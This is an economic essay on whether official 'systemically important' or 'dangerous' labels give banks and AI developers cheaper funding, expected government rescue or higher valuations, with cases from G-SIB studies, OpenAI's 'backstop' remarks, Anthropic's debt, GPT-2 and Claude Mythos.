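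The sample has 85 US banks, 23 of them at or above the $50 billion threshold for automatic designation. Investors usually fear crashes more after living through one. Among the smaller banks, average tail risk was 64.4% higher in 2010–2017 than in 2001–2007. Among the large banks, it rose during the crisis and then fell almost exactly to its pre-crisis level.

Investors may have feared less for the large banks because they expected the government to rescue them, or because stricter rules had made them safer. To separate these explanations, Ngo and Puente-Moncayo studied what happened when the rating agency S&P lowered the US government's credit rating from AAA to AA+ on 5 August 2011. The prospect of a rescue is worth less if the government has less money, but no rule for banks changed that month. The large banks' average tail risk tripled from the month before, while the small banks' hardly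 changed. The result held after they controlled for the possibility that large banks owned more government bonds.

This is good evidence that investors were counting on the government in 2011, but weaker evidence that the designation was the reason. The government had put $204.9 billion directly into banks during the crisis, 82% of it into those above $50 billion, so investors could have learned from the bailouts alone which banks it would save. The downgrade also set off a worldwide fall in share prices, which may have hit banks with large trading businesses harder. The large banks' tail risk was back to its earlier level by December, although S&P had not restored the rating. If investors had come to doubt the government's ability to pay, the doubt would probably have lasted longer.

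Another test compares banks in neighboring size classes. US rules became stricter at $10 billion, $50 billion and $250 billion in assets, but tail risk was significantly lower only for banks just above $50 billion, where the label began. Resolution plans, tougher capital standards and Federal Reserve stress tests also began there, so the rules could still explain the result. It is harder to explain by the rules why tail risk didn't drop further above $250 billion, because only those banks faced the heaviest capital requirements.

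### Lenders' reactions to the lists

Banks can borrow cheaply without being on an official list. *Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector* (2025) covers bonds that Canada's six largest banks issued between 1990 and 2010, before the regulator named them as systemically important. Large banks borrowed more cheaply than small ones even after adjustment for risk. Naming a bank can lower its borrowing costs further only if it makes lenders more certain of a government rescue than they already were.

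In *Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?*, a study for the European Commission, Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues (2020) tested this on European banks. A credit default swap (CDS) insures a lender against a borrower's default, and its yearly price, the CDS spread, behaves much like the credit spread in the formula. The researchers tracked CDS spreads through the leaked lists of 2009 and 2010, the publication of the selection method, the first official list and six yearly updates.

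At the early announcements, the CDS spreads of the listed banks moved less than those of other banks. Lenders may have felt partly protected from the announcements' effects on banking in general. Results for the later lists were mixed, and Bellia and colleagues suggest that those lists contained less information. Few European banks joined or left after 2012, so lenders learned little from the updates.

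In *The Impact of the Designation of Global Systemically Important Banks*, Violon, Durant and Toader (2020) looked for a slower effect in the yearly accounts of 97 large banks from 22 countries between 2005 and 2016. They compared how G-SIBs and other banks changed after 2011, found no effect on the G-SIBs' funding advantage, and concluded that the distortions of too big to fail persist. Their "designation" includes everything that came with it, such as requirements for capital and loss-absorbing debt and closer supervision, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the name. They also measured funding cost as the average interest on deposits. Governments insure many deposits at banks of every size, so a change in rescue expectations might barely affect that measure.

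### The case that rescues became less likely

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. It found that, for the same risk of insolvency, US G-SIBs paid about 170% more after the financial crisis than before it for wholesale debt, which is money borrowed from professional investors, usually without deposit insurance. The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) summarizes the estimates for six banks. Before the crisis, market prices implied about a 5% chance that the government would let an insolvent bank's lenders take losses. The implied chance rose to about 10% after the crisis, and later to as much as 20%.

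Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019) set out an early version of the method in slides with the same title. They first measured each firm's distance to default:

distance to default = (log V − log V\*) / σ

V is the market value of the firm's assets, V\* is the value at which its owners would let it default, and σ is how much the asset value typically varies in a year. A firm with assets 10% above the default point and a σ of 5% has a distance to default of about 1.9. The researchers then estimated how CDS spreads depend on this distance, allowing for periods when investors demanded more for bearing any default risk. In the model, only big banks can expect a rescue, so if a big bank pays less than its distance to default predicts, the difference is attributed to π.

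The rescue probability, π, also affects the distance. A bank that lenders expect the government to save can borrow cheaply, which makes its shares more valuable and lets its owners hold on longer before defaulting. Berndt and colleagues therefore had to solve for π and the default point together.

In the early version, Berndt and colleagues could not determine the chance of a rescue both before and after the crisis, so they assumed the later figure and estimated the earlier one. The last column follows from the formula and is the chance of no rescue after the crisis divided by the chance of no rescue before it.

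| Assumed chance of rescue after the crisis | Estimated chance before | Implied rise in the spread at equal default risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 63% | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 56% | 2.0 times |
| 0% | 49% | 2.0 times |

The spread roughly doubles under any of the assumptions. The published version gives far higher chances of a rescue, about 95% before the crisis and 87% on average after it. But the chance of no rescue still rises from 5% to 13%, which multiplies the spread by 2.6, close to the reported 170% increase. The evidence that lenders lost protection is therefore much firmer than any estimate of how likely a rescue is.

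Falasconi reached a similar conclusion with a different method. He estimated the probability of default from the prices of puts that pay out only if a bank's shares collapse, then divided the CDS spread by that probability. The result is the loss lenders expect if the bank defaults, or (1 − π) × L. It rose from about 11% before the crisis to about 21% in 2010–2019. The rise could also mean that a failed bank's assets would fetch less, so he used a model of the economy to separate the causes. He estimates that lower expectations of a rescue raised large US banks' spreads by 28 basis points, weaker finances raised them by 18, and tighter capital rules lowered them by 12, for a net rise of 34.

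The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest US banks, cites Berndt and colleagues to argue that the implicit guarantee has weakened materially. It notes that insuring these banks' debt cost about 0.25% a year in 2007 and about 1% in 2022, although their capital had more than tripled. It is fair to call the guarantee weaker, but an 87% chance of rescue is still a large subsidy, which would cut the spread in the worked example above from 100 basis points to 13.

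### What the fall says about naming

All six banks in the published study are on the global list, and the study compares the years before and after the crisis. Its estimate therefore includes the effect of everything that changed lenders' minds in between. Duffie names two causes: the US government let Lehman Brothers fail, three years before the first G-SIB list, and governments then passed "bail-in" laws. Under these laws, the authorities turn part of a failing bank's debt into shares, so that its lenders pay for the recapitalization instead of taxpayers.

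Changes this large could hide an effect of naming. If lenders to the bank with a 2% chance of default and a 50% loss first put the chance of a rescue at 80%, they would charge a spread of 20 basis points. Suppose a list then raised that chance to 85%, which would lower the spread to 15 basis points. If bail-in laws later reduced the chance to 60%, the spread would rise to 40 basis points. A researcher who compared only the first year with the last would find that the spread had doubled and would miss the 5-basis-point reduction caused by the list.

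Falasconi found that most of the rise in expected losses was among G-SIBs. Before the crisis, lenders to G-SIBs expected smaller losses than lenders to other banks did, and after 2010 they expected larger ones. The 2019 slides also cover 18 big US banks that were not on the global list. If the chance of a rescue after the crisis was 20% for both groups, it had fallen from 63% for the G-SIBs and from 52% for the others. These results suggest that any reassurance lenders took from the global list was smaller than the doubts about rescues they developed over the same years. They don't rule out some reassurance, because the G-SIBs also had the most protection to lose and faced the strictest rules.

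Ngo and Puente-Moncayo's results conflict with this less than they seem to. They measured fear among shareholders and compared large banks with small ones, whereas Berndt and colleagues measured what lenders charge for a given risk of insolvency. In 2008 the government rescued many banks by buying new shares, which supported the old ones, so shareholders may have expected similar help again. Lenders, meanwhile, may have noticed that the law now allowed the authorities to impose losses on them. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo object to debt prices as evidence because lenders to a healthy bank have little reason to watch its risks, and because only 17 of their 85 banks had CDS contracts in 2010. The first objection makes small movements in spreads hard to interpret, but it applies less to a lasting rise of well over 100% at equal risk.

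### European bonds

In the Bundesbank technical paper *Analysing funding costs advantages using European primary market bond yield spreads*, Bednarek and Roling (2021) studied what banks paid when they issued new bonds. Their data cover 74,980 bonds from 28 European countries between 2000 and 2019. They define the yield spread as the difference between a bond's yield and that of a German government bond with the same maturity.

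| Year of issue | Median spread, systemically important banks | Median spread, other banks |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 9 basis points | −12 |
| 2011 | 150 | 125 |
| 2012 | 211 | 238 |
| 2016 | 95 | 103 |
| 2019 | 83 | 128 |

The important banks paid more than the others to borrow until 2011, and less from 2012, the first full year after the global list came out. The list may not have caused the change. In 2014, 2015 and 2016 the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the two groups issued very different bonds, with a median issue of €27.5 million among the important banks and €4 million among the others. The important banks also issued few bonds before 2008, so the early medians are less reliable.

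After controlling for each bank's credit risk and for economic conditions, Bednarek and Roling found no evidence that systemically important banks had a funding advantage, and they could not show that the reforms had raised these banks' costs. In one version of the analysis, which tracked the resolution reforms step by step as they took effect, G-SIBs' funding costs did rise relative to other banks'. The direction agrees with the American results, but Bednarek and Roling treat the overall evidence as mixed and draw no firm conclusion from that version. The study weakens the claim that naming gives banks cheap debt everywhere, and it also gives reason not to assume that European lenders lost as much protection as American ones did.

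### Growth and risk-taking

Violon and colleagues found that the named banks' growth slowed, whereas one would expect them to expand if naming had been a reward. The average G-SIB's total assets grew by 10.3% a year in 2005–2011 and by 0.5% in 2012–2016, while growth at the other large banks fell only from 12.6% to 8.5%. The G-SIBs' return on equity came under pressure, but the study found no harm to lending. Duffie thinks losing the subsidy made these banks less eager to grow. The capital surcharge may also have slowed them, since it rises with a bank's importance.

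The average combines two different responses, according to *Does regulation only bite the less profitable?* (Goel, Lewrick and Mathur, 2021), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. Only the less profitable G-SIBs reduced their systemic importance relative to similar banks outside the list, while the more profitable ones kept growing in step with their unlisted peers. Among the less profitable G-SIBs, those near the edge of a bucket reduced their systemic importance most. A bank whose score for systemic importance falls from 235 to 229, for example, moves from the second bucket to the first and needs half a percentage point less capital.

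Profitable banks can build up capital from earnings and lose more income if they shrink, so they may accept a surcharge that would lead a weaker bank to shrink. Goel and colleagues searched banks' annual reports for mentions of the G-SIB rules to find out when banks began to respond. They settled on 2015, the year before the surcharges began to apply, when JPMorgan reported taking "dramatic actions" to reduce its surcharge. The banks had already been on a public list for about four years, which suggests that they were responding to the capital requirement rather than to being named.

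A bank can also take more risk without growing. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo compared large and small US banks before and after the crisis and found that the large ones had become relatively riskier in several ways:

| Large banks compared with small banks | 2001–2007 | 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term wholesale funding, share of liabilities | 3.0 points higher | 10.2 points higher |
| Loans to other banks, share of assets | 1.1 points higher | 5.1 points higher |
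| Estimated insolvency risk | 10.3% lower | 20.4% higher |
| Total capital, share of risk-weighted assets | 5.9 points lower | 0.8 points lower |

They interpret this as moral hazard, because the large banks took more risk even as they caught up on capital. But the gaps in bad loans and in the overall volatility of the banks' shares didn't change. Some of the shift toward short-term funding may come from a change in the sample. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which rely heavily on such funding, became bank holding companies only in September 2008, so the regulatory accounts used in the study probably don't include them before then.

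Falasconi describes the opposite change, in which after 2010 large banks withdrew from risky markets such as junk bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies. In his model, lower expectations of a rescue explain about half of the rise in the extra return banks demanded for holding risky assets, and tighter regulation explains most of the rest. The two accounts measure different risks, one in how banks fund themselves and the other in what they buy, and neither isolates the effect of being named.

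### Making lenders bear the losses

Lenders seem to have responded most when governments showed that they would impose losses. Bellia and colleagues cite a study by Schäfer, Schnabel and Weder di Mauro of five European bail-ins between 2011 and 2014. CDS spreads rose after the bail-ins, especially the one in Cyprus, which is consistent with lenders thinking a rescue less likely. In the United States, the rating agency Moody's used to rate the biggest banks higher than their own finances justified because it expected government support. Slides from Berndt and colleagues show that this increase had disappeared by 2019.

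Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, cited in the same slides, concluded in 2016 that the Dodd-Frank Act had not significantly changed investors' expectations of support. A bail-in law works only if lenders believe that a government will use it in a crisis, and in 2020 Duffie noted that no government had yet tried it on an extremely large bank. In 2023 the Swiss government helped UBS take over Credit Suisse, a G-SIB close to collapse. Berndt and colleagues' data end in 2022, according to the Australian National University, where Berndt and Zhu work, so their estimates can't show how lenders reacted to the takeover.

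These studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A list can give lenders a subsidy by revealing which firms a government considers indispensable. Rules that make lenders pay for a failure can remove that subsidy, provided lenders believe the government will apply them. In the American data, the rules appear to have had the larger effect, though much of the old subsidy remained.

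## Would a dangerous AI developer be rescued?

Regulators designate a bank as systemically important because its collapse would do harm, so lenders learn that the government has a reason to keep it from failing. Governments label an AI model dangerous because its operation might do harm. A lender who hears that a model can break into computer networks therefore learns that the government has a reason to restrict it, and a restriction could deprive the developer of revenue it needs to repay its debts. In the spread formula for banks, this news gives no direct information about π, the chance of a rescue, and it may raise p, the chance of default.

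A dangerous model also stays dangerous when its developer goes bankrupt. The failed company might no longer be able to pay the staff who protect the model from theft, and its creditors might want to sell the model to the highest bidder. A government that had labeled the model dangerous would have good grounds to step in. But it could take custody of the model, or hand it to another company, without paying the developer's lenders anything. Governments protected banks' creditors in 2008 because they feared creditors' losses would spread the panic. Lenders to an AI developer can't assume that a government worried about a model would protect them too.

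### When a label could still point to a rescue

A danger label could make a rescue more likely if the state wants the ability it fears. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's model Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for general release and given it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. An agency that came to rely on such a model would want its developer to survive, or at least someone to keep the model running.

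Dependence can also come from ordinary commercial use. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) warned of systemic risk if businesses throughout the economy relied on one model or a few, and suggested regulating the leading producers somewhat like public utilities. Like a bank, an AI developer in that position would do harm if it suddenly failed. However, the current labels are poor measures of this kind of importance. The European presumption depends on training computation, and Mythos earned its reputation for danger while it had few users.

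A developer's debts and contracts could make its collapse costly too. The rating agency S&P lowered the software company Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, on 9 July 2026, according to PPC Land. OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future business, 董 reported in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. S&P warned that if OpenAI got into serious trouble, Oracle would be left with data centers it could not fill, and that an OpenAI collapse would also badly hurt Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

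Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, consider such links relevant to financial stability if developers and their suppliers borrow heavily to build, if companies fund one another in a circle, or if loans are secured on assets whose value depends on the boom continuing. They add that AI has not produced the widespread household debt of a housing bubble. These financial risks have little to do with dangerous capabilities. A company with harmless models could owe as much to as many firms, so lenders would learn little from a danger label about whether a developer would be rescued for this reason.

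### The "backstop" remarks

The clearest evidence that a developer saw value in government support comes from OpenAI. At a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November 2025, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the company's infrastructure spending. Egypt Independent reported that she said a guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and raise the loan-to-value, which is the share of an asset's price that lenders will finance.

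The two effects reinforce each other. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, and lenders will finance 60% of it at 9% interest. The developer must provide the other $4 billion and pay $540 million a year in interest. If a guarantee persuades lenders to finance 90% at 5%, the developer provides only $1 billion and pays $450 million a year in interest, even though it has borrowed 50% more.

Friar retracted the remark the same day. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She said she had meant that American technology depends on government and industry building capacity together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also rejected the idea, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled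 out a bailout.

But in October, OpenAI had already asked the administration in writing to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers and to use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to provide grants or loan guarantees. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed this out in a letter to the White House on 18 November (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suspected that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until the government had no choice but to pay.

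Anton Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, is more sympathetic to the requests. He thinks that after Friar's remark, critics wrongly treated reasonable proposals to support the whole industry as attempts to secure a bailout. A guarantee on a particular project is narrower than a promise to save the company, but it is worth more to that project's lenders than an implicit guarantee, because the government has actually promised to pay. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI wanted public help to borrow more cheaply, but much weaker evidence that lenders expected a rescue. OpenAI argued for help on the grounds of industrial capacity and did not mention how dangerous its models were.

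### The value of seeming too big to fail

Leicht doubts that OpenAI's main aim was a bailout, since a rescued company might never regain the trust of investors and the public. He thinks OpenAI benefits from the impression that it would get one, which makes politicians more reluctant to withdraw their support for AI and reassures partners and investors considering risky deals. The impression rests on the stock market's dependence on the AI boom, OpenAI's many deals with companies and foreign governments, and AI's importance to national power. Sacks could reply that the country needs AI but not OpenAI in particular. Leicht, however, finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry would get through an OpenAI collapse.

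On this account, Friar's remark hurt OpenAI. Investors could take comfort from the possibility of a rescue as long as nobody mentioned it, but once she raised it in public, officials had to reject it.

Leicht also gives several reasons to think a bailout is unlikely. The US government saved carmakers in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many people in politically important places, and it saved the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California. Its strategic value rests partly on beliefs about future progress, which investors and politicians might abandon in the same crash that made a bailout necessary. Other companies could use the data centers and chips, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert. AI companies are also unpopular, so a politician who rescued one would lose support.

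An official danger label is relevant to Leicht's second point, about strategic value. The result of a classified test of hacking ability does not depend on the developer's revenue, so a model that crossed the government's threshold could still look vital to national security after a crash. This may be the most plausible way for a danger label to make a rescue more likely.

Campaigners are trying to make a bailout harder. In November 2026, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog, urged Democrats to refuse public money for rescuing the industry under all circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*). Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* similarly urged policymakers to prepare to resist demands for a bailout.

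### A government with shares

OpenAI has also discussed making the government a part-owner. In July 2026 it was reportedly offering a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at its $852 billion valuation. The government would hold the shares through a public wealth fund and pay nothing for them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Altman proposed that every leading US developer contribute the same share, and that the plan might need an act of Congress.

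President Trump has been open to the government taking stakes in the leading AI developers but has not committed to it. When asked in September why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Trump said the government had made about $60 billion on its 10% stake in Intel. Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

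Banks with more state ownership gained less from designation, which suggests that investors already saw state ownership as a sign of support. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be a much weaker sign. If OpenAI lost half its value, the government would lose $21.3 billion on paper, which might be less than the cost of a rescue. A fund that owned 5% of every leading developer would have even less reason to save one of them, because some of the failed company's customers would move to the others.

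Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Part-ownership might therefore protect a developer more from the consequences of a danger label than from bankruptcy.

### What lenders charge

Anthropic's loans offer the best available test of whether lenders expect a rescue. The company leases many of its chips from special-purpose companies that borrow to buy them. In a $35 billion deal in 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, which carried an interest rate of 5.75%. About $4.4 billion was junior debt that exposed lenders to the risk that Anthropic itself would default, and yielded about 8.5%, according to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, which is based on documents obtained by the *Financial Times*.

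The gap of 2.75 percentage points is roughly the extra return lenders wanted for relying on Anthropic instead of Broadcom. If they expected to lose 60% of their money in a default and saw no chance of a rescue, the gap would imply a yearly default probability of 0.0275 / 0.6, or 4.6%. If they put the chance of a rescue at 50%, the same gap would imply 9.2%, so the gap alone cannot establish how likely they thought a rescue was.

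It can, however, make it implausible that lenders were very confident of a rescue. If they had put the chance of rescue at 87%, the average estimate for the largest US banks after the financial crisis, the same gap would imply that Anthropic had a 35% chance of defaulting each year. Even if half of the gap compensated lenders for other things, such as the difficulty of reselling the loan, the implied chance of default would be about 18%. That is hard to believe of a company that held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026).

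A second deal followed in the autumn, with $42 billion of senior debt guaranteed by Broadcom and $18 billion of junior debt. The junior debt carried a 10% coupon, according to *Anthropic拿垃圾债评级，那OpenAI未来发债会是什么水平* (用钱之道, 2026). Lenders thus charged more than before, though they also took on about four times as much junior debt.

The credit ratings support the same conclusion. Before the first deal, the agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. KBRA had only limited information, which did not include free cash flow, and it used a risk score instead of a full financial model. Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that bankers for Anthropic and OpenAI have pressed the larger agencies for investment-grade ratings. In November, fund managers still expected a BB rating for Anthropic, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could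 receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). 用钱之道 explains that bond investors look at a company's age, the stability of its profits and the size of its fixed commitments. By those standards, it mattered little that Anthropic had a higher market value than JPMorgan Chase. The standards do not include government support, which once raised Moody's ratings of the biggest banks.

S&P's concern about Oracle's dependence on OpenAI also suggests that the agency was not confident the government would make sure OpenAI could pay its bills.

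SpaceX, which launches satellites for the US military and is spending heavily on AI, is a useful comparison because its strategic importance is not in doubt. Reuters reported that all three major rating agencies gave it investment-grade ratings in June 2026. But its bonds then traded at wider spreads than those ratings implied, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*. Expected state support should have narrowed the spreads. Investors may have had other reasons to dislike the bonds, but the case provides no evidence that strategic importance alone makes debt cheap.

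### How much debt there is to make cheaper

Even if lenders firmly believed in a rescue, a company with little debt would gain little, because its shareholders would benefit mainly through lower interest. Anthropic had $6.2 billion of current debt at the end of June 2026, all of it in convertible notes owed to Amazon, according to *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”* (董, 2026). If an expected rescue lowered the interest on that debt by a full percentage point, Anthropic would save $62 million a year. The bank in the earlier example saved $900 million from a slightly smaller reduction because it had $100 billion of debt.

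Anthropic's leases that have not yet begun, mostly for computing and infrastructure, grew from about $50 billion to $321 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus. If the owners of those facilities could borrow the whole amount for one percentage point less and passed on the saving, Anthropic would save $3.2 billion a year. Anthropic can borrow another $77 billion in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Alphabet.

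The interest margin on Anthropic's $15 billion credit line is 1.25 percentage points at a BBB− rating and 0.75 at an A rating. If a designation led rating agencies to assume state support and raise Anthropic from BBB− to A, the company would save up to $75 million a year on that line.

Some of the benefit of a rescue would go to other companies. Lenders with a Broadcom guarantee could already recover their money from Broadcom, so a government rescue of Anthropic would largely protect Broadcom. Oracle would gain in the same way from a rescue of OpenAI. Suppliers may therefore have as much reason as the developers to argue for a rescue.

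### Takeover or closure

A government that thinks a developer is dangerous might take it over or shut it down instead of rescuing it. Trump told *TIME* that he would not nationalize the leading developers. *The Cairo Review*'s essay also considers a sudden takeover unlikely, because it would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution. It expects the government to increase its control in stages, starting with required reporting, then a say over releases, then classified development and priority access. A model with a widely recognized dangerous capability could speed this up, as could military dependence, a training run that officials learned about too late, or a Chinese breakthrough.

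Full nationalization would not necessarily wipe out shareholders, since the government might have to compensate them, though perhaps at a price depressed by the crisis that led to the takeover. Lenders could even gain if the state took on the company's debts. Closure would be worse for both shareholders and lenders, because a developer that can't sell its models would have little money to pay them.

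AI developers already risk partial closures. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning of a reported way around its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The government responded to a dangerous model by limiting its use, at the developer's expense.

The gradual form of control is more ambiguous. *The Cairo Review*'s essay compares its likely result to the defense industry, where companies are privately owned but do classified work and give the government priority in a crisis. Lockheed was in roughly that position when the government rescued it. A developer might therefore become more likely to be rescued as it lost some of its freedom to decide what to release.

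For a developer funded mainly by shareholders, even a small risk of closure can outweigh a better chance of rescue. A company might have shares worth $800 billion, debts of $50 billion, and a 10% chance of eventual default, in which case lenders would lose half their money. If a label raises the chance of a rescue from 10% to 30%, the gain is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $500 million. Suppose an order to withdraw the company's main model would destroy a quarter of the shares' value, or $200 billion. The label would then cancel its own gain if it made such an order 0.25 percentage points more likely. A bank with $50 billion in shares and $800 billion in debt would gain $8 billion from the same change in the chance of rescue, and its chance of losing a quarter of its share value would have to rise by 64 percentage points to cancel that.

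## When a warning works as proof of capability

A danger label can make a developer more valuable even if nobody expects a rescue. Investors cannot inspect an unreleased model, and most could not judge it if they could, so a warning about what it can do may be their best evidence of how good the developer is. A convincing warning raises what they will pay for the company, unless their worry about the danger outweighs that evidence.

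### How investors update on a label

Suppose a laboratory is worth $200 billion if it is at the frontier and $40 billion if it isn't, and investors put the chance that it is at 30%. They value it at 0.30 × $200 billion + 0.70 × $40 billion, or $88 billion. Now suppose an authority gives a danger label to 90% of frontier laboratories and, by mistake, to 5% of the others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a labeled laboratory is at the frontier:

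P(frontier | label) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 89%

The top of the fraction is the chance that a laboratory is at the frontier and gets the label, and the bottom is the chance that it gets the label at all. With the chance that it is at the frontier revised to 89%, investors value the laboratory at about $182 billion. Without the label, the same rule gives 0.03 / 0.695, or about 4%, and the value falls to about $47 billion.

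The gain depends heavily on what investors believed beforehand:

| Chance of being at the frontier, before | Value before | Value if labeled | Value if not labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $48 billion | $118 billion | $41 billion |
| 30% | $88 billion | $182 billion | $47 billion |
| 60% | $136 billion | $194 billion | $62 billion |
| 95% | $192 billion | $199.5 billion | $147 billion |

Investors who were already 95% sure have little left to learn, so the gain is only about $7.5 billion. It is largest, at about $99 billion, when they start out 19% sure. A label therefore benefits a laboratory most when its ability is otherwise hard to see, as with a secretive start-up that has no product. Anyone can try OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so those companies are much closer to the 95% case.

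The bottom row also shows why a famous laboratory might want a label that makes it worse off. Suppose the label brings $10 billion of compliance costs. The labeled laboratory is then worth $189.5 billion, less than the $192 billion it was worth before labels existed. But if only its rivals were labeled, investors would value it at $147 billion.

All of this assumes that the label is selective. If developers label their own models, some will exaggerate. If 90% of frontier laboratories and 60% of the others carry the label, the valuation of the laboratory that started at $88 billion rises only to about $103 billion. If every laboratory carried the label, none would gain from it.

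Investors can also learn from a warning how far the frontier has moved. Suppose a warning about a new model persuades them that a frontier laboratory is worth $260 billion instead of $200 billion. If they were already 95% sure that a laboratory was at the frontier, its valuation rises from $192 billion to $249 billion, far more than the $8 billion it could gain by removing their remaining doubts about its rank. But its rivals' valuations would also rise by much of that amount if investors expect them to catch up soon.

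### Apple's "weapon"

Apple once used a danger label in its advertising. Its Power Mac G4, launched on 31 August 1999, was fast enough to fall under US export controls on high-performance computers. The Pentagon banned sales of the 400 MHz model in 50 countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*. Apple responded with a television commercial that showed tanks surrounding the computer. The narrator said the US government had classified it as a weapon, and he called PCs with Intel's Pentium chips "harmless."

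The label suited an advertisement because the government restricted the computer for its speed, which was also why customers bought it. But anyone could measure the speed, so the classification added little to what an informed buyer knew. It probably worked more as a memorable comparison with Intel for people who did not read benchmarks.

Apple nevertheless pushed behind the scenes to ease the export rules while it joked about them in public, according to *Steve Jobs Turned a US Export Restriction Into a Marketing Moment* (2026). The restricted countries included Russia, China, India and Israel. TechJunkie explains that sales of such computers there required US government approval and strict controls on their use.

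The restriction probably cost Apple little, because the limit was already due to rise. The Clinton administration had authorized a higher one in July 1999, before the G4 went on sale, and it took effect in January 2000, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*. Apple therefore lost at most about five months of sales in those countries, minus any purchases that buyers only postponed. It is unclear from Apple's total sales that autumn whether the advertisement made up for this loss, because Motorola was also struggling to supply enough G4 chips. A short restriction is close to ideal for a company that wants to advertise it, because the company can keep telling the story after sales resume.

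### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (numbers that a model learns in training), because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released a much smaller version and samples of the full model's writing.

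Many researchers thought the warning was overblown. Machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton titled his response *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It said then that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By that time, two graduate students had trained and published a model of the same size using about $50,000 of computing.

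The danger turned out to be much smaller than the announcement suggested, at least that year. Outsiders could see from the samples that the capability was real. Investors care mostly about capability, so a warning can raise a developer's value even if it is wrong about the harm.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI five months after the announcement. The publicity may have helped, but OpenAI had also set up a company in March that could take outside investment, which it could hardly do as a nonprofit. An investor of Microsoft's size can send engineers to examine the technology, so a public warning should matter more to people who can't, including most buyers of listed shares.

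### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic (2026) said the model's abilities "could reshape cybersecurity". The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic instead offered it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before others had models as good.

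The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. About 50 organizations had access at first. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organizations.

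Anthropic published that count itself, but inventing it would have been risky because the partners included Google, a direct competitor, and several partners had to repair their own products. On the day of the announcement, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for the restriction in a blog post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

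Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, confirmed the capability more directly. It reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no human defenders, so the test did not establish that the model could breach a well-protected company. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos also suggests that the capability was real, since an intelligence agency has no interest in generating publicity for a developer.

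On 28 May, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its previous round, in February, had valued it at $380 billion. Excluding the new money, the company was valued at $900 billion in May, about 2.4 times its valuation a little over three months earlier.

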